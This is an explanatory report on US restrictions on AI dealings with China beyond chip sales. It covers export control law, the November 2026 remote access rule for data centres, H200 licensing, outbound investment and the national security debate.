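# US Restrictions on AI Dealings with China Beyond Chip Sales: Cloud Services, Model Access, Investment and Cooperation

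## What the restrictions cover and which laws they rest on

The United States has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has also added restrictions on what American companies, investors and researchers may do with Chinese AI firms when no chips are sold. These cover rented computing power, access to AI models, investment, personal data and joint research. Several agencies run them under different laws. Some are in force, some are still proposals, and the government withdrew one of the most ambitious without enforcing it.

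A hypothetical AI developer in Hangzhou illustrates how far the restrictions reach. It buys no chips, but rents time on US-designed Nvidia processors in a Malaysian data centre. Its engineers use an API to send requests to a US model that stays on its owner's servers. A venture fund in California holds a tenth of the company's shares. Two of the company's researchers are writing a paper on medical imaging with a group at an American university, using scans of American patients.

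The Malaysian rental falls under the newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of most export controls. Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will supply a large volume of computing power to a company like this one. The fund's stake falls under the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program, which bans some American investments in Chinese technology firms and requires notice of others. The joint paper is not subject to export controls once it is public, but unpublished technology that the American group shows its Chinese colleagues may be, and a Justice Department rule on bulk personal data may forbid handing over the scans.

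It is harder to say which rules cover the calls to the American model. BIS has historically held that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on a US server, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). American developers' own bans on Chinese customers therefore matter here as well as the law. A subsidiary in Singapore would not help the Hangzhou company much, because several of the rules depend on where the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters.

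### What counts as an export

Most of the rules come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file counts as an export. It also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations call a deemed export. Under BIS's definition, a conversation can be a release, and so can a look at a machine that reveals how it works. Object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, is exempt from the deemed export rule.

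A deemed export needs a licence if the same transfer to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency would need one, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress by Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021). BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed export applications in 2019, about 4 per cent of all the applications it received. Of the 1,320, some 44 per cent concerned Chinese nationals.

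The EAR also apply to goods after they leave the United States. Sending a server from Singapore to Malaysia is a reexport. Handing it to a new user within Malaysia, or putting it to a new use there, is an in-country transfer. Either can require a US licence, even if nobody involved is American.

That reach depends on the phrase "subject to the EAR", which defines the limits of BIS's jurisdiction. The phrase covers everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. It also covers certain foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. This last provision, the foreign direct product rule, lets the United States control a processor made in Taiwan and bought by a firm in Malaysia.

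The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that anything subject to the EAR needs a licence only where another part of the regulations requires one. For example, a pencil in an Ohio shop is subject to the EAR, but its owner may post it to Paris without a licence.

These controls all apply to goods, software and technology. Computing time is none of these, and BIS concluded in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, Wiley reports. The November 2026 rule works around this by attaching the licence to the chips in the data centre rather than to the rental contract. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in January 2026, would bring certain kinds of remote access directly under the export control statute.

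### Licences and how officials decide on them

A licence requirement means that a transaction needs permission. A review policy tells officials how to treat the application, and it often matters more than the requirement. Under a presumption of denial, the application will almost certainly fail. Under a presumption of approval, it is close to a formality, and case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Two countries can therefore face the same requirement with opposite prospects. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed AI models anywhere in the world, with a presumption of approval for a list of allies and a presumption of denial for everyone else.

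Licensing policy for China has varied by item and year. The Congressional Research Service (2021) described a presumption of denial for items under national security controls that would make a direct and significant contribution to China's military. Applications under the November 2026 rule on data centres get case-by-case review.

Fergusson and colleagues set out the procedure's fixed timetable. Within nine days of registering an application, Commerce must decide it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other agencies. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. An agency has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, Commerce may treat it as having no objection. Disagreements go to an operating committee, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet members, all within 90 days of registration.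 A cabinet member who disagrees with the board's decision can appeal to the president, who has no deadline. An exporter whose application is denied can argue that buyers can readily get a comparable product from a non-American source, and in some cases this argument reverses the denial.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorizes the EAR, sets criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. The civil penalty is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

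### Item, destination, end use and end user

A licence requirement can depend on the item, usually in combination with its destination. BIS gives each entry on its Commerce Control List a classification number, and advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090. The EAR sort countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The November 2026 rule added a destination control on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers with an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

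End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the product, and end-user controls on who the buyer is. The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. Both kinds can cover a product that is not on the Commerce Control List, such as an ordinary component bound for a weapons programme. The first Bush administration expanded these "catch-all" controls to slow the spread of chemical, biological and missile technology, and they were applied to data centres much later. Many end-use controls apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR define knowledge to include having reason to know, so avoiding questions does not protect an exporter.

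More than one control can apply to the same export, so a sale that clears one may still need a licence under another. An American exporter that ships Nvidia servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre now needs a licence because of the destination. If the data centre is in Norway, the destination alone does not require a licence, but the exporter still needs one if it knows that the Hangzhou company will rent a large part of the machines.

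### Who runs what

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the president. The old statute controlling exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, lapsed repeatedly. From 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months, presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date, ended this reliance on emergency powers.

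But ECRA covers only exports, so it does not apply when an American fund buys shares in Hangzhou. For investment and data, the government returned to emergency powers. IEEPA lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate or block a wide range of transactions. The Treasury runs most economic sanctions under IEEPA, which was also the original basis for the outbound investment programme. The COINS Act of December 2025 then gave that programme a permanent basis in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national security. The Justice Department's data rule also rests on IEEPA. The department separately prosecutes criminal breaches of export controls.

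The State Department licenses weapons exports. The Pentagon has a say in Commerce's licensing decisions. A defence authorisation act also requires the Pentagon to publish the 1260H list of what it considers Chinese military companies.

The formal division of labour between agencies does not always show who made a decision. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the agency's own November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

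### The chip controls in brief

BIS issued the first controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later. The controls classify chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The law firm Cleary gives the main thresholds as a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 together with a performance density of at least 5.92, which covers smaller chips with high performance for their size. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the higher threshold. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to such processors, and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 it tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers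 and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026 new licensing terms loosened the policy further by reopening a path for H200 sales to China. Interest in Congress in restricting cloud access grew the same month, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), found the two developments hard to reconcile. The November 2026 rule then formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but an important part survives. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies to destinations worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

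### "SI" in place of "AI"

The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are the same chips. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" ("SI") instead of "artificial intelligence" ("AI"). The order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, as *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) points out. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. It includes spam filters, so the term "SI" does not indicate how capable a system is. Older regulations and contracts keep the old term. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

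### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

The last column gives the position in early December 2026, except where it names another date.

| Date | Measure | Body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Commerce | In force, with later changes |
| October 2023 | Revised chip thresholds and wider country coverage | Commerce | In force, with later changes |
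| January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers | Commerce | Proposed |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Commerce | In force |
| January 2025 | Outbound Investment Security Program takes effect | Treasury | In force |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licences for advanced chips and some model weights | Commerce | Mostly rescinded November 2026; never enforced |
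| January 2025 | Customer checks for chip factories | Commerce | In force; tightened November 2026 |
| March 2025 | Entity List additions in Chinese advanced chips, AI and quantum computing | Commerce | In force |
| April 2025 | Limits on transfers of bulk personal data to China | Justice | In force |
| December 2025 | COINS Act on outbound investment | Congress; Treasury | In force; orders new regulations |
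| January 2026 | Licensing path for Nvidia H200 sales to China | Commerce | In force as of January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | Congress | Proposed as of January 2026 |
| September 2026 | Executive Order 14434: "SI" replaces "AI" in new official texts | White House | In force |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Commerce | In force since 19 November; comments open to 19 January 2027 |
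| November 2026 | Licences for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Commerce | In force since 19 November; same comment period |

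## The national security argument for going beyond chips

Supporters of restricting more than chip sales argue that advanced AI helps armed forces and intelligence services, and that the Chinese state can use any capability Chinese companies have. They also argue that computing power, foreign models, money and know-how can partly substitute for one another, so a company short of one can rely more on the others. In their view, a ban on chip sales alone is therefore only partly effective.

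The leakage is well documented, but there is much less public evidence of what China's military gets from commercial AI companies. Someone can accept all four claims and still reject a particular rule, because the argument does not establish what the restrictions should achieve.

### Military and intelligence uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues in the preamble to the November 2026 rule on data centres that a company with enough computing power can train and run models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities". Its examples are more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, as well as "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation". Algorithmic theft presumably means stealing software and models.

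The official reasons for restricting investment are broader. The Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule, says that President Biden's Executive Order 14105 of August 2023 concerned countries that exploit American investment, including the "intangible benefits" that often come with it. A good venture fund gives a start-up managerial help, introductions to skilled people and a reputation that attracts other investors, so an American stake can matter even in a country with plenty of its own capital.

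In the COINS Act of December 2025, Congress objected to investments that benefit a foreign adversary's military modernisation, surveillance state or human rights abuses. The last two concerns go beyond defence, so they cover investment in a company that sells face recognition only to Chinese police, even though that company may pose no danger to American forces.

Hardly anyone in the Washington debate denies that AI matters to national security. The disagreement is over how to protect the American position. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has argued for selling more chips to China, but his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), also calls winning the AI competition "imperative for our national security". At the same hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized",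 and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of risking that security for profit, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between the defence sector and the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he set up a Communist Party commission to oversee it, with himself as chair. The policy encourages defence laboratories to find civilian markets for their inventions, and private companies and universities to supply the armed forces. Private companies do much of China's leading AI work, so American officials worry most about what they supply to the military.

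China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. American regulators have acted on this kind of risk before. In October 2021 the Federal Communications Commission revoked China Telecom's authority to operate in the United States, finding it "highly likely to be forced to comply with Chinese government requests". It reached the same conclusion about China Unicom three months later.

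The state has the power to make such demands, but the public record of how often it does so is patchy. In a 2026 report on how China obtains American AI technology, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party claims that capabilities acquired through fraud and grey markets are "systematically absorbed into military, intelligence, and public security programs". The report spends one sentence on this claim and describes no case of the military using a Chinese company's model.

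Other cases show that Chinese military institutions want American commercial technology and can get it. In 2024 researchers from several institutions, including the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' main research institute, published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. They had built it on an early version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta offers for download. The House Select Committee cites the case of Cadence, an American supplier of chip design software, which agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for exporting its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology through front organisations.

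No Chinese AI developer gave its own models to the military in either case, though American officials worry most about that kind of transfer. The ChatBIT researchers didn't need such a transfer because they could download an American model.

Supporters of tighter rules can answer that a government that waits for proof will act too late. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a military laboratory has a copy, and these laboratories seldom disclose what they have. This is a reasonable way to treat a serious risk when secrecy makes proof hard to get. But the argument then rests on potential access, so it applies to every capable company in China, regardless of its conduct.

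### Why a ban on chips alone leaks

Suppose a Hangzhou developer wants a model that writes good software but can't buy the Nvidia chips to train one. It can rent the same chips in Malaysia, or pass its customers' requests to an American model through an API instead of training its own. It can also train a smaller model on the American model's answers, which is called distillation and takes much less computing power than training from scratch. With enough money, it can buy more of the weaker chips that remain on sale, or hire engineers to get better performance from them.

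None of these fully replaces the missing chips. A cloud rental ends with the contract, an API provider can close the account, and hiring skilled staff does not make a processor faster. But a company that combines several of them may get most of what it wanted from the chips.

Renting is the best-documented route. The House Select Committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres to access Nvidia chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which American companies may not sell to China. According to the committee, Chinese companies train their best models on American chips abroad and use domestic chips largely for less demanding work at home.

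Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, made the same point when he introduced his bill on remote access in 2025. He told Congress that "physical export controls" do not reach a company that uses American technology through the cloud, as ABC News reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The bill has since passed the House. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly said, when it announced the November rule, that the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

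Substitution also limits what any new restriction can achieve. If Chinese companies turned to rented chips when they could not buy them, some will turn to smuggled chips, domestic chips or more efficient training when they cannot rent. The value of closing one route therefore depends on how many others stay open. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, treats closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes as a prerequisite for either of two opposite policies, bargaining with Beijing or strict enforcement.

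### The House Select Committee's case

The House Select Committee makes the fullest official statement of the argument, maintaining that without Western supplies "China could not field a competitive AI industry". It treats AI as a stack in which manufacturing equipment makes chips, chips train models and models power applications. As evidence, it cites China's dependence on foreign suppliers at nearly every level.

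China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign chip-equipment makers, such as the Dutch company ASML. It still cannot produce 5-nanometre chips at scale, which the committee attributes to a 2019 American and Dutch decision to keep the most advanced lithography machines out of the country. Chinese plants also produce almost none of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

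As a result, Huawei's leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, is comparable to the H100, an older Nvidia chip. American officials estimate Huawei's 2025 output of advanced AI chips at no more than 200,000, and some of that output relied on foreign factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million chip components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, which diverted them to Huawei.

The committee's starkest comparison comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculates that the United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times China's quality-adjusted capacity for advanced logic chips. The institute raises the effective advantage to 170 to 180 times because only 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei's Ascend chips are usable, against 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate of Huawei's yield varies fourfold, so the final figure is less precise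 than its narrow range suggests.

The upper levels of the stack depend on the West too. Most Chinese developers still use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. The committee accuses several of them of copying capabilities from American models through fraudulent accounts. It also cites reports that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, was working on its next major model with several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips.

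This evidence shows that Chinese companies use Western supplies on a large scale and go to great trouble to get them, but not that they couldn't compete without them. The committee concedes that shortages "have not stopped China's progress at the model layer", because DeepSeek and others turned to smaller models that need less computing power. It also reports that Chinese plants have upgraded older ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI.

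Some of the committee's language should also be read with care. The heading "What China Must Steal" covers both plainly illegal conduct and conduct that, the committee admits, existing law does not always reach. The committee also called restrictions on cloud access "non-existent", but that was before the November rule.

The committee wants the law to treat remote access to controlled chips or models as equivalent to an export, because an engineer in Hangzhou can train the same model on a processor in Johor, Malaysia, as on one in the same building.

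### Three aims that call for different rules

The security arguments of American officials and lawmakers serve three separate aims: denying AI to the Chinese military, keeping a general American lead, and stopping dangerous misuse by anyone. A rule that suits one aim can be useless or excessive for another.

Denying AI to China's military requires rules about customers and uses. The US government would bar sales and services to the Chinese armed forces, their universities and their suppliers, but not to a medical imaging company. The policy would succeed even if China's consumer AI industry flourished, provided that the armed forces got nothing from that industry.

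To keep a general lead, the government has to limit how much computing power Chinese companies get in total, whatever they do with it. The November rule mostly does this. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by citing weapons and espionage, but the licence requirement depends on where a customer is headquartered and how much computing power it uses, so a Chinese developer of tutoring software can trigger it. Morrison Foerster similarly describes the whole series of controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies use to develop frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes.

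How much a lead is worth depends on how AI will develop. Rhodium Group sees the current dispute as being about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and many China hawks think the first country to automate this work fully may gain a decisive advantage, in which case a lead of a few months would matter a great deal. Huang and his allies see such automation as one more step in normal development.

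Supporters of strict controls on China, including Anthropic, also argue that the controls would let American developers slow down if advanced AI is dangerous enough to warrant it. In their view, American developers could safely slow down only if China did too.

The risk that anyone might misuse AI is a separate problem, and nationality is a poor guide to who will. Restrictions based on Chinese headquarters would not stop a criminal group in Norway that wants help with a pathogen or malware. Identity checks for cloud customers, safeguards in the models themselves and good security around model weights would do more to prevent such misuse. The Commerce Department proposed fairly similar identity checks in January 2024, though they would cover only the foreign customers of American cloud providers.

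IST asks what end state American export controls are meant to achieve and how to measure their success. The government has given no single answer, which makes several of the objections below hard to settle, because a rule that looks poorly designed to constrain the Chinese military may still be a good way to preserve an American lead.

### The breadth of "dual use"

Dual-use goods were always a broad category, but a general AI model has many more uses than a machine tool or a centrifuge. The same model can translate a menu, find a bug in a hospital's software and find a way into a power company's network. If a model counts as dual-use because it could support military work, then nearly every capable model qualifies, and so does nearly everything that helps to build one.

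The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responds by limiting controls according to scale and purpose. The November rule applies only to large volumes of computing power, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show users. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat".

Such lines keep the rule from covering everything, but both have weaknesses. Volume indicates how capable a model might be, but not what its owner will do with it. The exemption for recommender systems does consider purpose, but a company can use the same processors to recommend videos and to train a language model, so someone has to check how they are used. Lines based on scale also leave out items that matter to some hawks. The House Select Committee, for example, complains that the chip controls omit the processors behind China's progress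 in robotics.

### Telling civilian from military customers

Officials' own records suggest that they struggle to separate civilian from military customers, which they would need to do reliably to target restrictions narrowly and avoid much of this trouble. A House committee released licensing data in November 2026 showing that BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or about 31 per cent of the total.

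Timing explains part of the contradiction. Some approved buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law. The Pentagon's label also doesn't establish that the armed forces will use a particular shipment. Tencent runs China's largest messaging service and could use 150,000 processors without any military involvement. The two departments were assessing different things about the same companies, and a licensing officer has to decide which assessment to follow.

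Compliance is harder to check after a sale. Inspections of chipmaking tools in China need the Chinese authorities' permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort by security personnel, according to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee. IST expects officials to have similar trouble auditing the conditions of the H200 licences once the chips are in China.

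This difficulty is the best argument for rules based on headquarters. An exporter can usually find out where a customer's ultimate parent is based, but is unlikely to learn what the customer will be doing in two years. Such rules harm Chinese companies with no military business and the Americans who would have served them. Whether that harm is acceptable depends again on the aim. It is an intended part of a policy to keep a general lead, but an unintended side effect of a policy to deny military uses.

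### H200 sales and the question of consistency

BIS reopened H200 sales to China in January 2026 and restricted rentals of such chips abroad in November. Critics find it odd that the government would worry about a Chinese company using a chip in Malaysia but let the same company install one in Shenzhen.

The January rule already contained a version of this oddity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200s exported from the United States to users inside China, where American inspectors have little access. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted the chips in other countries.

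Under the conditions BIS attached, an exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait for their orders, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips. The buyer must screen its own remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of those based in China and certain other countries. According to the agency, the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed America's, which still leaves China room for a good deal of progress.

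Defenders of the sales also make a commercial argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang argues that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. On this reasoning, Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia chips and software have less reason to support Huawei, and their dependence gives Washington leverage.

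IST finds no sign of this happening. It concludes that the sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and do not appear to change Beijing's drive for its own chips. Chinese officials can let in as many American processors as they want and still require buyers to take domestic ones. The House Select Committee quotes Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, on the motive: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better". The committee adds that every H200 uses scarce memory and packaging capacity that could have served American customers.

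Another defence is that the H200 belongs to an older generation than the B200s ByteDance was reportedly renting. That would justify restricting rentals of the newer chips only, but the November rule covers advanced chips of both generations. BIS also approved about 24 times as many H200-class chips as ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia, and although a B200 is considerably more powerful than an H200, it is nowhere near 24 times as powerful.

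The contradiction is smaller in law than it appears. Since November, both H200 sales into China and large rentals abroad have gone through case-by-case review, so officials could apply one standard to both once they decide what it should be. If BIS wants to deny AI to the Chinese military, approvals for companies that the Pentagon ties to that military are hard to defend. A policy of keeping a lead can allow a limited supply of older chips, provided the limit is low enough to preserve that lead.

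Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States enforced its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, it would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027, instead of 6 times. The estimate combines all three measures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the H200 sales.

By 2030, China's own chip production matters about as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, the American advantage would be 17-fold if Chinese chip production grew slowly and 5-fold if it grew quickly. Under a more accommodating policy, which would let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, the advantage would be 3-fold with fast growth and 5-fold with slow growth, about the same as under strict enforcement with fast growth.

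Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees no contradiction in current policy. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said on 20 November, and "the remote access has been curtailed," according to ABC News. For now, the dispute is more about whether chip sales should be allowed than about actual sales. Nvidia said that week that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite having approvals, after what it described as limited deliveries.

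## Rented computing power and the November 2026 remote access rule

When Scott Bessent made his remark about remote access, the rule behind it was one day old. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent as many as it could afford in Malaysia, Japan or the United States, usually without anyone needing a licence. Section 744.24 of the EAR now requires a licence for chips that will serve Chinese companies on a large scale from data centres outside the United States. It does not cover rentals from US data centres.

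### Why renting did not count as exporting

Export controls developed around things that cross borders. In a cloud rental, the chips stay in place. The customer sends a program and data over the network, and the provider's machines run the program and send back the results. BIS's January 2009 opinion rested on the fact that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to its foreign customers. The customer can still be an exporter. For example, an American engineer who uploads controlled designs to a server in Malaysia has exported them, whoever owns the server.

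A January 2011 opinion applied the same reasoning to the provider's staff. Because the provider does not export its customers' data, it needs no deemed export licence to let foreign administrators run its systems. BIS reaffirmed its general position in 2014. As a result, Wiley notes, data centres could give remote access to customers in places where sending the machines would have required a licence.

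BIS wrote all three opinions years before it controlled any chip for its usefulness in AI. From October 2022, the opinions meant that Chinese companies could still legally rent access to advanced chips they were no longer allowed to buy.

A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in a third country or from one in the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, treats these as separate loopholes. BIS had some power over rentals in third countries because it could attach conditions on remote use to chip export licences, though it seldom did. It had very little power over rentals in the United States, because a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia is not exported, even if the company has a foreign parent.

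### How much Chinese companies rent

In December 2025, Tencent signed one of the largest known contracts, with the Japanese cloud company Datasection. According to Tan, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about $80,000 per chip. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. These contracts cover more than 53,000 Blackwell chips when combined with the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia.

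Nobody has published a total, so the known contracts only set a minimum. Tan writes that at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries, but doesn't say how many got it. He also expects much of the new capacity in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. He thinks Chinese companies probably rent from data centres in the United States too, but information on that is much scarcer.

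Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, has attracted the most attention, and accounts often conflate two suspicions about it. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that it is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, describes a suspicion that it diverted the chips themselves to China. Before 19 November, only diverting the chips would have been illegal. Megaspeed openly rented out chips in Malaysia, which was an ordinary business.

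*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed's former head reportedly helped arrange the deals. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to this executive, and BIS issued its rule a few days later. Huang has since returned to his post.

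Smuggling and renting are hard to tell apart in practice, because a data centre in Johor may be renting out its chips or sending them on to Shenzhen. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If that is roughly right, a rule on rentals addresses only part of the problem, which helps explain why BIS combined it with a separate control on five countries.

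### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of rented computing power, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), to identify their foreign customers. Each provider and its foreign resellers would have to collect a customer's name, address, means of payment and network addresses, and verify the customer's identity. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then restrict or forbid particular accounts.

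The proposal rested on two executive orders, signed by Trump in January 2021 and Biden in October 2023. Trump revoked the Biden order, the source of the reporting duty for AI training, when he returned to office in January 2025. The department has not made the rule final. A final rule would still do little about the rentals described above, because it would cover a Japanese or Malaysian provider only if it resold an American company's service.

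BIS tried a narrower approach in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It published guidance that an exporter may need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country and that the models will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance applied existing end-use controls to a new situation and created no new requirement. An exporter might well find out who a cloud provider's customers are, but it is far less likely to learn that one of them is training a model for a Chinese intelligence agency, so the guidance could have applied to very few rentals.

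The most direct approach is a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the export control statute to let BIS regulate remote access itself, in the United States as well as abroad. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and a revised version passed the House in January 2026 with support from both parties. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls, according to Tan.

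Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the Senate version, S. 3519, also has sponsors from both parties: Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The Senate had not passed it by 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues still listed it among the legislation to come. The act would give BIS authority to write rules, so it would not restrict anyone until BIS had written them.

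### What section 744.24 requires

BIS issued its November rule without waiting for the Senate. It used an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into force before taking comments. Under the rule's main condition, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

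The condition covers the chips in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, except high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in entry 4A090 that contain them. It also covers the associated software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. The EAR's usual allowance for a small share of American parts does not apply, so an American chip is still covered when it is mounted in a foreign server.

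Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centres in countries under American arms embargoes. Under the rule, China includes Hong Kong.

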